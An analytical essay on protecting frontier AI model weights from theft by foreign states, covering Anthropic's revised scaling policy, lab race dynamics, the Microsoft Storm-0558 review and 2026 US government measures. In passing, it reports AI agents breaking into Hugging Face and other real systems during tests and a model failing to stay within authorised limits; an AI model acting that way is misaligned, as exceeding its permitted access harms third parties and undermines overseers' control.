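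A close American competitor limits how much the country loses if one company slows down. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI would take the lead after two months, so the United States wouldn't fall a year behind where it would have been. Anthropic's argument that a lone slowdown makes the world less safe therefore depends mainly on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead than with a competitor, rather than on keeping the American lead. That may be true, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it, and every company that believes the same about itself will conclude that it mustn't slow down.

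Aschenbrenner thinks the length of the lead also affects safety. In his view, a country one or two years ahead would have time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas one only one or two months ahead would be in a desperate race. If he is right, the theft of a model endangers a careful developer's safety work as well as its market position. This is awkward for a company that justifies staying ahead by pointing to its safety research.

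### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone held back. If the AI race were like this, all the leading labs would prefer that everyone slow down to secure their model weights, and a deal they could enforce would help all of them.

In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky denies that the current situation is like this. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, although Anthropic's policy itself attributes the change to "a collective action problem". He says his post gives his own view of what changed, while the company's announcement gives its leaders' view.

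If most labs want a deal, Anthropic can help bring one about by promising to match the others. But if some labs simply want to win, such promises will achieve little, and only a law can hold those labs back. Karnofsky agrees that the world can't leave the problem to the companies.

Anthropic did make some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
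- If all the competitors with such models can show strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own models if it has to.
- Whatever the models' abilities, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

thezvi notices that the most likely case is missing, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic promises no delay in that case. Since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, it is also roughly the situation Anthropic is in.

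Karnofsky concedes that these promises mostly signal intentions. A company can't see its competitors' safeguards well, and often can't see their unreleased models at all, so a stricter rule might force it into a costly pause that nobody thought useful. This is a fair objection to promising a pause, but a less persuasive one to letting outsiders check each lab's security, because those checks would give the companies some of the information they lack.

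He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. While the evidence is ambiguous, he expects that people would think Anthropic was deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He compares the situation to a game in which the player who is winning can most credibly offer a draw. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but doesn't want to promise one before he knows the circumstances.

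### Did Anthropic break a promise?

According to thezvi, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some also told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve this. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic's staff were presenting state-level security as a firm promise while the company, by its own later account, already expected to need governments' help with safeguards against states.

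Written evidence supports part of this. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the passage in which Anthropic committed to pausing. He now says he was only explaining what the policy's conditions were, not claiming that they would never change. thezvi finds Habryka's reading of the exchange more convincing, and it does seem more natural.

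Karnofsky defends the changes by arguing that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it could not change the policy. He wants people to judge the changes on their merits.

One of those merits concerns honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it lacked the security those thresholds required. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a rule that punishes a company for reporting bad news can make its reports less reliable, and outsiders depend on those reports to know when a model has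 become valuable enough for a state to target.

Habryka and Karnofsky both think the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka writes that he had long told people state-proof security was out of reach for the company, and that employees told him to defer to their head of security. He wants Anthropic to answer for having made the promise, while Karnofsky mostly wants to discuss whether the new policy is better.

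Habryka also describes a harm unrelated to Anthropic's reputation. When people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he replied that China would just steal the weights. They answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. The promise made the race look safer than it was. If more people had known that no lab could keep a determined state out, some might have been less keen on racing.

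thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break the old rule, but expects other labs to become less willing to accept costs for safety. Williams and Freund share this worry, since many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and some may copy the weaker promises without the new reports and roadmap. They still prefer an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, says the company misjudged how the political environment would develop.

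### What the pauses of August and September 2026 show

A few months after the rewrite, the two leading companies did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests, halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

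In September OpenAI went further, pausing the training of its latest models and saying it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

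It is therefore hard to argue that a leading developer can't pause at all without falling behind. Each company paused after its own incidents, without waiting for a law or a formal agreement. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run, so the August pause evidently didn't ruin its plans. Two weeks is also much shorter than the 1.8 months in the example.

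But the companies paused mainly to control their own models. A developer has strong selfish reasons to act when its agents attack other people's computers, because the victim knows and can complain, sue or call the police. The theft of a model mostly harms people outside the company, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how much companies would give up to keep a foreign state out.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August, so their pauses don't show how much a company loses if it stops while all its competitors continue. The pauses were also far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind when he rejected a pause to achieve security that could withstand state attackers.

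Anthropic's six-week delay in November is more relevant, because one of its main purposes was to protect the weights. In April, thezvi had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Six weeks may be too short to count, and OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step, so Anthropic wasn't entirely alone. But Anthropic delayed its model with strong competitors close behind, when its policy requires no delay, so it has been willing to do more than it promises, at least for a few weeks.

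## Is defence against foreign states a company's job or a government's?

Anthropic's policy didn't require the six-week delay, so the company could present it as something extra. But if developers owe the public protection against foreign spies, such a delay is only part of what they owe. Whether they owe that protection is a separate question from whether they can provide it.

No developer leaves defence against foreign states entirely to the government, but the argument for doing so is worth examining in full because even some of the companies' critics accept parts of it.

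### The case for the government

National defence is the textbook example of a public good. It protects everyone in a country whether or not they pay, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to others. A private seller can't easily charge for it, so states fund armies through taxes. If better security keeps a hostile state from getting a model that would help it break into hospitals and power grids, every hospital and power company benefits without paying the developer. On this view, a developer that spends billions on keeping out a foreign intelligence service is paying for part of the country's defence itself.

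Companies also can't punish a foreign state. A company that broke into a foreign agency's computers to delete stolen weights would probably be committing a crime, and might start a conflict its own government didn't want. It can only defend itself, while the attacker can fail and try again. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as their top priority, ahead of every technical measure.

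Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". If no company can keep out a top intelligence service on its own, then none can be at fault for failing to do so.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief in early 2025, applies some of this reasoning to theft from AI developers. It argues that companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources", and points out that the US government already helps to protect defence manufacturers and sensitive research from foreign spies. Under its recommendations, companies would still guard the weights, and the government would mostly help them through measures such as threat intelligence, voluntary guidelines and a lead agency to coordinate support.

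The piece's main concern is models that companies use internally and haven't released, because Chinese hackers could know more about them than American officials do. A government can't protect a model it doesn't know about, so even if defence were entirely the government's job, the developer would have to tell officials what it had built.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, two researchers at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that responding to cyberattacks and recovering from them has traditionally been the government's job and should stay that way. They are discussing attacks that people carry out with AI, and their reasoning doesn't apply as well to theft from AI developers, because it depends on where the urgent work is. An AI company can write a patch for a software flaw, but it can't install the patch on a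 water utility's fragile, understaffed systems. With theft, much of the urgent work is inside the developer's own systems.

They also hold AI companies partly responsible for cyber defence because the companies' technology creates new threats, and this claim applies better here. OpenAI similarly writes in its cyber defence plan that the new level of AI capability "creates a new responsibility". Like them, OpenAI is discussing defence in general, which it calls a team effort that includes government agencies, cloud platforms and security companies.

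### The case for the company

Much of the disagreement about duty is over whether protecting model weights is more like paying for an army or fitting a filter to a factory chimney. A town attacked by a foreign army usually did nothing to cause the attack, whereas a developer makes the weights that spies want, and does so because it expects to profit. A factory that filters its smoke isn't doing the town a favour, because the factory produced the smoke.

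The comparison with smoke is imperfect, because smoke does harm by itself, whereas weights do harm only if somebody steals and misuses them. But a company can share responsibility even when the thief is fully guilty, just as a bank should have a vault even though a robber is to blame for the robbery. A company is also more responsible for a crime it could foresee, and AI developers can foresee attempts on their weights. QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, cites research that found more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024.

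The developer also decides who can access the weights, how many copies exist and whose data centres hold them. A government can't change any of this without the company's agreement or a law.

The public-good argument is better at showing that companies will do too little to protect their models than at settling who should pay for more protection. The government could close the gap by giving the company a grant or by requiring it to spend its own money, and the weights would be equally safe either way. But a grant would make dangerous models look cheaper to build than they really are, so companies would build too many of them. This is a good reason to make the company pay as long as it keeps the profits. The reason is weaker when the government wants the model for its own purposes, because it can then pay as a customer.

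It is also getting harder to say which attacks are a matter of national defence. Riley (2026) reports in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that one person with AI can now run hacking campaigns that used to take a state. That finding too is about attacks made with AI, but such a person could also attack an AI developer. If companies must defend themselves against criminals and leave states to the government, it is unclear who is responsible for stopping a criminal with the capabilities of a state.

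### Can a developer owe what it can't do?

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so AI developers can't have a duty to stop every attacker. They can still have a duty to make a serious effort, just as doctors owe every patient competent treatment even though they can't cure everyone.

Whether a developer can meet its duty also depends on what the duty is. Someone who can't build a cage strong enough for a tiger has no duty to build one, but they do have a duty not to buy the tiger. Likewise, a developer's duty might be either to protect a dangerous model or not to build it yet. That duty would be impossible only if the developer could do neither, and a developer can always wait. Even after training a model, it can delete the weights or keep them offline. A developer that trains the model first and then points out that no adequate defence exists has put itself in that position.

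The usual reply is that if the developer waited, a rival would build the model and the foreign state would steal it from the rival. On this view, waiting would do no good, or would even do harm if the rival were less careful. This is a serious argument, but anyone who makes it accepts that the developer could wait, so it is no longer an argument about impossibility.

If waiting would put a more dangerous company in the lead, that is a reason for a developer not to wait. It isn't enough to say that someone else would do it anyway, because that would also excuse a guard who takes a bribe that the next guard would have taken. A developer that goes ahead to keep a rival from leading is claiming that the world is safer with its model than with the rival's. For theft, that is true only if the developer protects its weights better than the rival would. The assessments that the Financial Times reported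 put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, so on that evidence neither can claim to be safer from theft than the other. Either could still claim to be safer in other ways, for instance because it takes more care over how its models behave.

Anthropic already accepts some duty to wait, because its policy promises a delay when the company is clearly ahead. It therefore disagrees with its critics less about whether a developer should ever wait than about how often a rival is close enough to make waiting pointless. When a rival is that close, the obvious remedy is a law that makes both companies wait. The government's job would then be to set rules for developers rather than to defend them against state attackers.

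### The Microsoft case

In 2024 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board judged Microsoft's conduct after the company had lost secrets to a foreign state. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and the accounts of more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

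When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's systems issue a token that gives them access and sign it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens without anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. This let the group get into practically any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

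The board found a series of avoidable errors:

- Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to that process. It had meant to retire the 2016 key that March, but the key still worked two years later, and no automatic alert told staff how old it was.
- The software that checked tokens didn't properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys.
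- Microsoft's systems accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued, because they didn't compare them with a record of genuine ones.
- Storm-0558 had already been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. It got in through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, and Microsoft failed to notice that the device wasn't safe before connecting it.
- Microsoft didn't discover the 2023 intrusion itself. The State Department did, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert, which it called Big Yellow Taxi.

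Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key, including one that it had a quantum computer, but still didn't know the answer when the board finished its review.

The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA considered the attack consistent with the work of a highly sophisticated state group. The board still concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

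The board had several reasons for holding Microsoft responsible. The threat was familiar, since investigators had linked the group to break-ins at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011. Google had responded by rebuilding its login systems, and other cloud providers also had protections that Microsoft lacked. Each technical safeguard that the board recommended was already used by at least one major provider, so Microsoft couldn't claim they were impossible. Microsoft also controlled the system, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. The board also thought that a company on which more than a billion customers and much of the government depend has to meet an especially high standard.

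One of the board's recommendations resembles the duty to wait, though it is milder than telling a company not to build its next model. The board wanted Microsoft's leaders to consider putting security ahead of new features across the company's cloud services until they had made substantial security improvements.

The verdict warrants some caution. The board learned about other providers' protections largely from those providers, which compete with Microsoft. US agencies were among the victims, so a government board had some interest in blaming the supplier. The board's finding that the intrusion was preventable also covered only this intrusion. As soon as Microsoft cancelled the key, the group tried to get back in with fraudulent emails, and a state that fails with one method can look for another.

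The case also doesn't settle what an AI developer owes. The board compared Microsoft with competitors that did better. If Anthropic is right that no developer can yet stop the most capable attackers, none of them would be at fault by the same comparison, even if security was weak across the industry. An outside standard avoids this problem. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, set out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack, designed for a company to put in place within six to twelve months.

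SL3 isn't meant to stop leading state services, but a state will use an ordinary weakness if it finds one. If government hackers stole a developer's weights through a gap that SL3 would have closed, the developer would be in much the same position as Microsoft. It would have a far better excuse if it had reached SL4 and the hackers had used a novel attack chain.

A developer's duty is stricter than Microsoft's because Microsoft could cancel the stolen key, but a developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights, so it has to do more to prevent the theft. On the other hand, the board's argument relied partly on the fact that Microsoft's customers had trusted it with their emails. Most people whom a stolen model might harm have no dealings with the developer, so the case for a duty to them has to rest more on the fact that the developer created the risk.

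The board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation for the loss of the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The board wants cloud providers to report every suspected state attack to the government, even when no law requires it.

AI developers haven't always been open about break-ins. In early 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). There is no public evidence that a state was responsible. But a company often can't tell at first who is behind a break-in, so if it wants the government to deal with foreign spies, it has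 to report intrusions before it knows who was responsible.

Companies may be less willing to report attacks if they are held responsible for them. According to the essay on QOSHE, Australia protects operators of critical infrastructure from some negligence claims over how they respond to incidents, so that they don't hide the incidents. A government could combine the two approaches by punishing companies for poor security or for concealing a theft, while being more lenient with those that report quickly.

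Public criticism may also do some good. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. The board's report can't explain all of that effort, because Microsoft had announced its reform programme in November 2023, four months before the board finished its report.

### What the critics want

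Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that the labs "could do a lot more" and should be required to, Free Press Journal reports. Her first point is hard to dispute if the companies are still at or below SL3. She also implies that they won't improve enough unless somebody makes them, as one would expect when most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Neuberger used to lead intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, so she knows this kind of attack from the attacker's side. In the press coverage, she doesn't specify what the law should require.

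Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Brianna Rosen, the other former official in that report, believes the companies also need more from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The two demands are compatible, because a company can need government help and still be doing less than it could on its own.

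Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, accepts the main premise of the case for making defence the government's job. He says that asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". But he thinks that the most advanced labs resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, and that the state should regulate them accordingly rather than leave them free to get on with their research.

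Arnold proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of medium-risk models would have to disclose and evaluate their risks, and the state would enforce secrecy for the most sensitive parts, such as the weights. High-risk models would need what he calls military-grade security. The government would audit the data centres, vet and clear the staff, and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. In return, it would help pay, which he describes as a strategic investment alongside the companies.

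Arnold made the proposal in August 2025, partly in answer to Dario Amodei, who had suggested that the law require developers to be more transparent. Arnold values transparency and has written about the harm excessive government secrecy does, but he doesn't think disclosure can stop a spy. He also objects that the authorities mostly catch spies after they have got in. That is a fair criticism of relying on prosecution, since convicting a spy doesn't recover the stolen weights.

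Arnold's plan would be hard to carry out. He wants to sort models into tiers by qualities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, which are difficult to measure. A developer would also have to know a model's tier before training it, because the tier determines what kind of building it should be trained in. Making research methods state secrets would also extend secrecy far beyond the weights.

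The essay on QOSHE proposes something narrower, a single set of binding minimum controls on how frontier labs store weights, train models and grant access to staff. It suggests rewarding companies that require several people to approve access to the weights, for example by making this a condition of federal contracts. It also calls for the government to announce that large-scale theft of AI technology will lead to sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, retaliatory cyberattacks.

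*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, borrows from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The government would define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal covers much more than theft, but it shows how the government could set the standard that companies must meet.

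The more control the government takes, the more it matters whether people can trust it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take control of frontier AI on security grounds. He thinks the security risks are real but fears that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" will end up controlling the most powerful models. He therefore wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. His worry is a reason to prefer binding rules and outside inspection to state-run labs.

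### Sharing the job

Gekker and colleagues take the middle position, that AI labs face state threats which "exceed what any single company can address alone". They based their priorities on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These experts considered deterrence most important, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents. They also wanted governments and labs to invest together in protection that no company could justify commercially. But the priorities also include audits of the companies' security, so the companies would have to show that they were doing their part.

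Some of the paper's authors have a financial interest in these recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, the security-testing firm, which Lahav and Nevo co-founded and own shares in. They say the proposals on audits and joint investment are among those that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Independent reviewers who knew about these interests checked the paper.

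The conflict of interest matters most for the advice to do more testing and auditing. It matters less for the top priority, deterrence, which neither company sells. A firm that works for both labs and governments may also be biased towards describing the job as shared, because this avoids blaming either group of customers. But The Cipher Brief, Rosen, and Ji and Lohn also support involving both sides, so the idea doesn't depend on Irregular alone.

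When companies and governments share the duty, each can wait for the other to act. The most sensible way to divide the work is by who controls what. The developer controls its own systems, so it should secure them, keep logs good enough to reveal a theft, report intrusions and hold off building what it can't yet protect. The government should supply the intelligence and deterrence that companies can't, and set rules that stop rivals from gaining an advantage by being careless. Each depends on the other, since a government can't punish a theft that nobody has noticed.

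A developer that says it needs the government's help could publish exactly what it needs, by when, and what it will do in the meantime. Outsiders could then see which side was causing delays.

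## Has the government taken the job on?

The US government has accepted part of the job on paper. In 2026 President Trump signed three documents that affect how well AI developers can protect their models:

- On 2 June he signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary programme for testing models that are unusually good at hacking.
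- On 5 June he signed a memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told security agencies to offer developers help.
- On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety accord, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length.

None of the three legally requires a developer to protect its weights. What they offer varies a good deal:

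| | Threat intelligence | Staff vetting | Testing | Secure facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Results of classified hacking tests, where appropriate | No | Government access for up to 30 days | No |
| Memorandum | Possible | Possible | Joint exercises possible | Help with data centres possible |
| Accord | No | No | Outside auditors | No |

### Help for companies that want it

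The memorandum matters most because it deals directly with protecting AI technology. Trump told the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. Besides the help listed in the table, agencies may support security research that companies can't do alone and give developers the sort of technical support that defence manufacturers already get.

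This nearly matches what Gekker and colleagues think only a government can supply, but it lacks counterintelligence and deterrence.

The word "may" also gives the agencies wide discretion. An agency that ran a few joint exercises with one company would arguably have complied. The help depends on available funds, and no company can go to court to get it. The article in The Cipher Brief had asked for a single lead agency, which would have given developers one place to go for help, but Trump divided the task among four officials and told their agencies to coordinate "when practicable".

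The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No partnership appears to have been announced by then, although agencies might prefer to keep one quiet. Later events suggest any help was limited. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models. The longest of the report's five groups of recommendations is about sharing threat information and strengthening defences. In December Brianna Rosen still thought the companies needed more government help.

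The offer wasn't new either. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces, recommended that security agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also recommended that the government set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. Eleven months later, Trump was still ordering agencies to develop such partnerships.

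### Testing a model doesn't protect it

In the executive order's statement of policy, the White House promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Most of the instructions that follow concern defending government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities against hackers who use AI, and none sets up a programme for protecting model weights. A new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws should help AI developers a little, since they run much of the same software as everyone else.

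Only the testing involves developers directly. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence.

Such tests measure what a model can do, so they can show a government that the model is dangerous but not whether its developer guards it well. The results could still help prevent theft. The NSA knows what state hackers can already do, so it is better placed than any company to judge how much a foreign service would gain from a particular model. If it shares that judgment, the developer will have a much better basis for deciding how much protection the weights need.

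Testing is also where the government has done the most. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models before release. These built on renegotiated Biden-era agreements, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a model built for cyber work.

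The new testing programme is harder to assess. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He didn't name the companies taking part or indicate whether the arrangement was fully running (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

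His remarks also suggest that the NSA wants the models partly for its own use. The agency could query a model on the company's servers, which needs no extra copy of the weights, or run it on government machines. Running it there would put a copy somewhere the developer doesn't control and give attackers another target. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk when the government gets access, but agencies with similar rules have lost secrets before.

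Under the reported terms, models under review stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. Fortune (2026) notes that the developer's own staff might also have only limited access. This would reduce the insider risk for a month, but a company may already have been using the model internally for much longer, and the review wouldn't make up for any weak protection during that time.

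### An accord about the companies' own duties

In the September accord, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This comes closer than anything in the June documents to assigning responsibility for safety. But the accord mostly concerns how models behave, including whether they hack into systems without permission, so it doesn't clearly assign responsibility for stopping foreign spies.

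Each company agrees to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. These arrangements could improve weight security if the companies choose to apply them to it. For example, an auditor might check whether limits on outgoing data work as the company claims.

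But there are no penalties for breaking the accord, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. A company that has agreed to a rule in principle will find it harder to call it unworkable later.

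### Where the government has acted against copying

The government has moved faster against distillation, where a rival imitates a model's answers. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the government agreed to share information with American developers to help them stop distillation. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly accused it of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China denied that its developers had done anything unfair and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

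This is at least the beginning of the kind of deterrence that only a state can provide. It also shows that officials will work with developers, including Anthropic, when there is a culprit and usable evidence. Distillation leaves traces in the developer's own records, but a theft of weights could go unnoticed, and then the government would have no culprit to threaten.

The House Homeland Security Committee also focuses on distillation. It found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and it recommends penalizing those responsible. Both branches have therefore paid attention to a way of copying models that doesn't involve stealing the weights.

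### Is the developers' request sincere?

Developers who mention government help only to excuse weak security would likely be vague about what help they want and reluctant to accept duties in return. The evidence on both points is mixed but mostly favours the developers.

In its March 2025 recommendations for the Action Plan, Anthropic asked for channels through which intelligence agencies could share threat information with AI labs, and for faster security clearances for industry staff. More than a year later, in the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to offer roughly the same things.

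Developers have also accepted that laws should bind them. Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for open and closed models. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, which Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology describes. One of its three proposals is to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because national rules would follow the states'.

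Such offers also serve the companies' own interests. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic's competitors too, including those that publish their weights. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese rivals. A single federal law is easier for OpenAI to comply with than many different state laws. Still, companies that merely wanted an excuse would have little reason to invite binding rules.

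These duties have little to do with theft. A company could pass every safety test and still have its weights stolen. The state laws in force or signed, in California and New York, require developers to disclose information about their models but not to adopt substantive safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Companies would make a more convincing offer if they accepted a binding standard for weight security, with a deadline, in exchange for specific kinds of help.

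Anthropic's complaint in February 2026 that the government was acting slowly was fair at the time. The June documents partly addressed it, but officials were reacting to what people might do with Anthropic's Mythos model, and protecting the model's weights became one task among many. According to the Center for American Progress, the process behind the executive order began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was very good at hacking.

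### Why cooperation is difficult

The first obstacle is secrecy. An intelligence agency that learns which engineer a foreign service is trying to recruit can't just email the company, because the message might reveal how the agency found out. Somebody at the company needs a clearance and a secure place to read the warning, and may be unable to explain it to the colleagues who have to act on it.

Much of the government's recent work is at least partly classified. The hacking test is classified, the June memorandum was to get a classified annex within 90 days, and the House Homeland Security Committee's report has one too. Agencies could produce unclassified versions that leave out their sources. These would be enough for many purposes, since a security team can replace vulnerable equipment without knowing which spy agency has been exploiting it.

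The second obstacle is the conflict between the government and Anthropic. By April 2026, Just Security was calling them "openly at odds", even though the government needed what the company made. In June the government placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before making the models available again. It isn't clear whether this work was meant to prevent theft of the weights or misuse by customers.

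The episode suggests that the government can make a developer improve its security quickly, though Trump ruled out mandatory licences for new models in the same month. It also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. A company that asks the NSA for help has to reveal something about its most powerful models and the weaknesses in its defences, and other officials could use that information to keep a model off the market.

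The June memorandum makes the relationship even more awkward. One of its policies is that no company should be able to disable, restrict or secretly change AI that the armed forces depend on. The White House ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a provision highlighted in a legal summary on Mondaq. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year, for instance to share threat intelligence. A developer in a dispute over how the military may use its model could therefore need a temporary exception to keep receiving warnings about spies.

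The memorandum doesn't name any company or bar a developer from a security partnership because of such a dispute. But two of the officials responsible for the partnerships, the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence, also have to end those contracts. A developer could reasonably wonder whether it can rely on them for security while it is in a dispute with them.

The third obstacle is the fear of state control. Agencies that vet a lab's staff and help secure its buildings gain influence over whom it hires and where its models run. A developer that wants to keep its limits on military use, or just its independence, may prefer weaker protection that it controls. That preference is understandable, but the public bears much of the risk. Clear limits on what agencies may do with their access would help, as would giving the protective work to officials who don't buy AI for the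 military.

### The Khanna letters

On 30 September, the day after the accord, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for information about their defences. Alper reported the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

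Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. He warned that China could erase America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. He argued that no country's security and prosperity had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

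The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Khanna couldn't compel them to answer him because Republicans ran the House. The companies would have good reason not to publish details, since attackers could learn from a list of failed attacks which ones a company noticed. They could still give the details to Congress in private, or publish only the number of serious attempts each year.

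A senior member of the China committee had to ask, which suggests that lawmakers lack this information. Intelligence agencies may know more than he does, but lawmakers can't judge whether developers need a legal standard, public money or both without knowing how often foreign intelligence services try to steal model weights and how close they come. The companies hold much of that evidence, so a company that wants the government to act has a reason to answer him.

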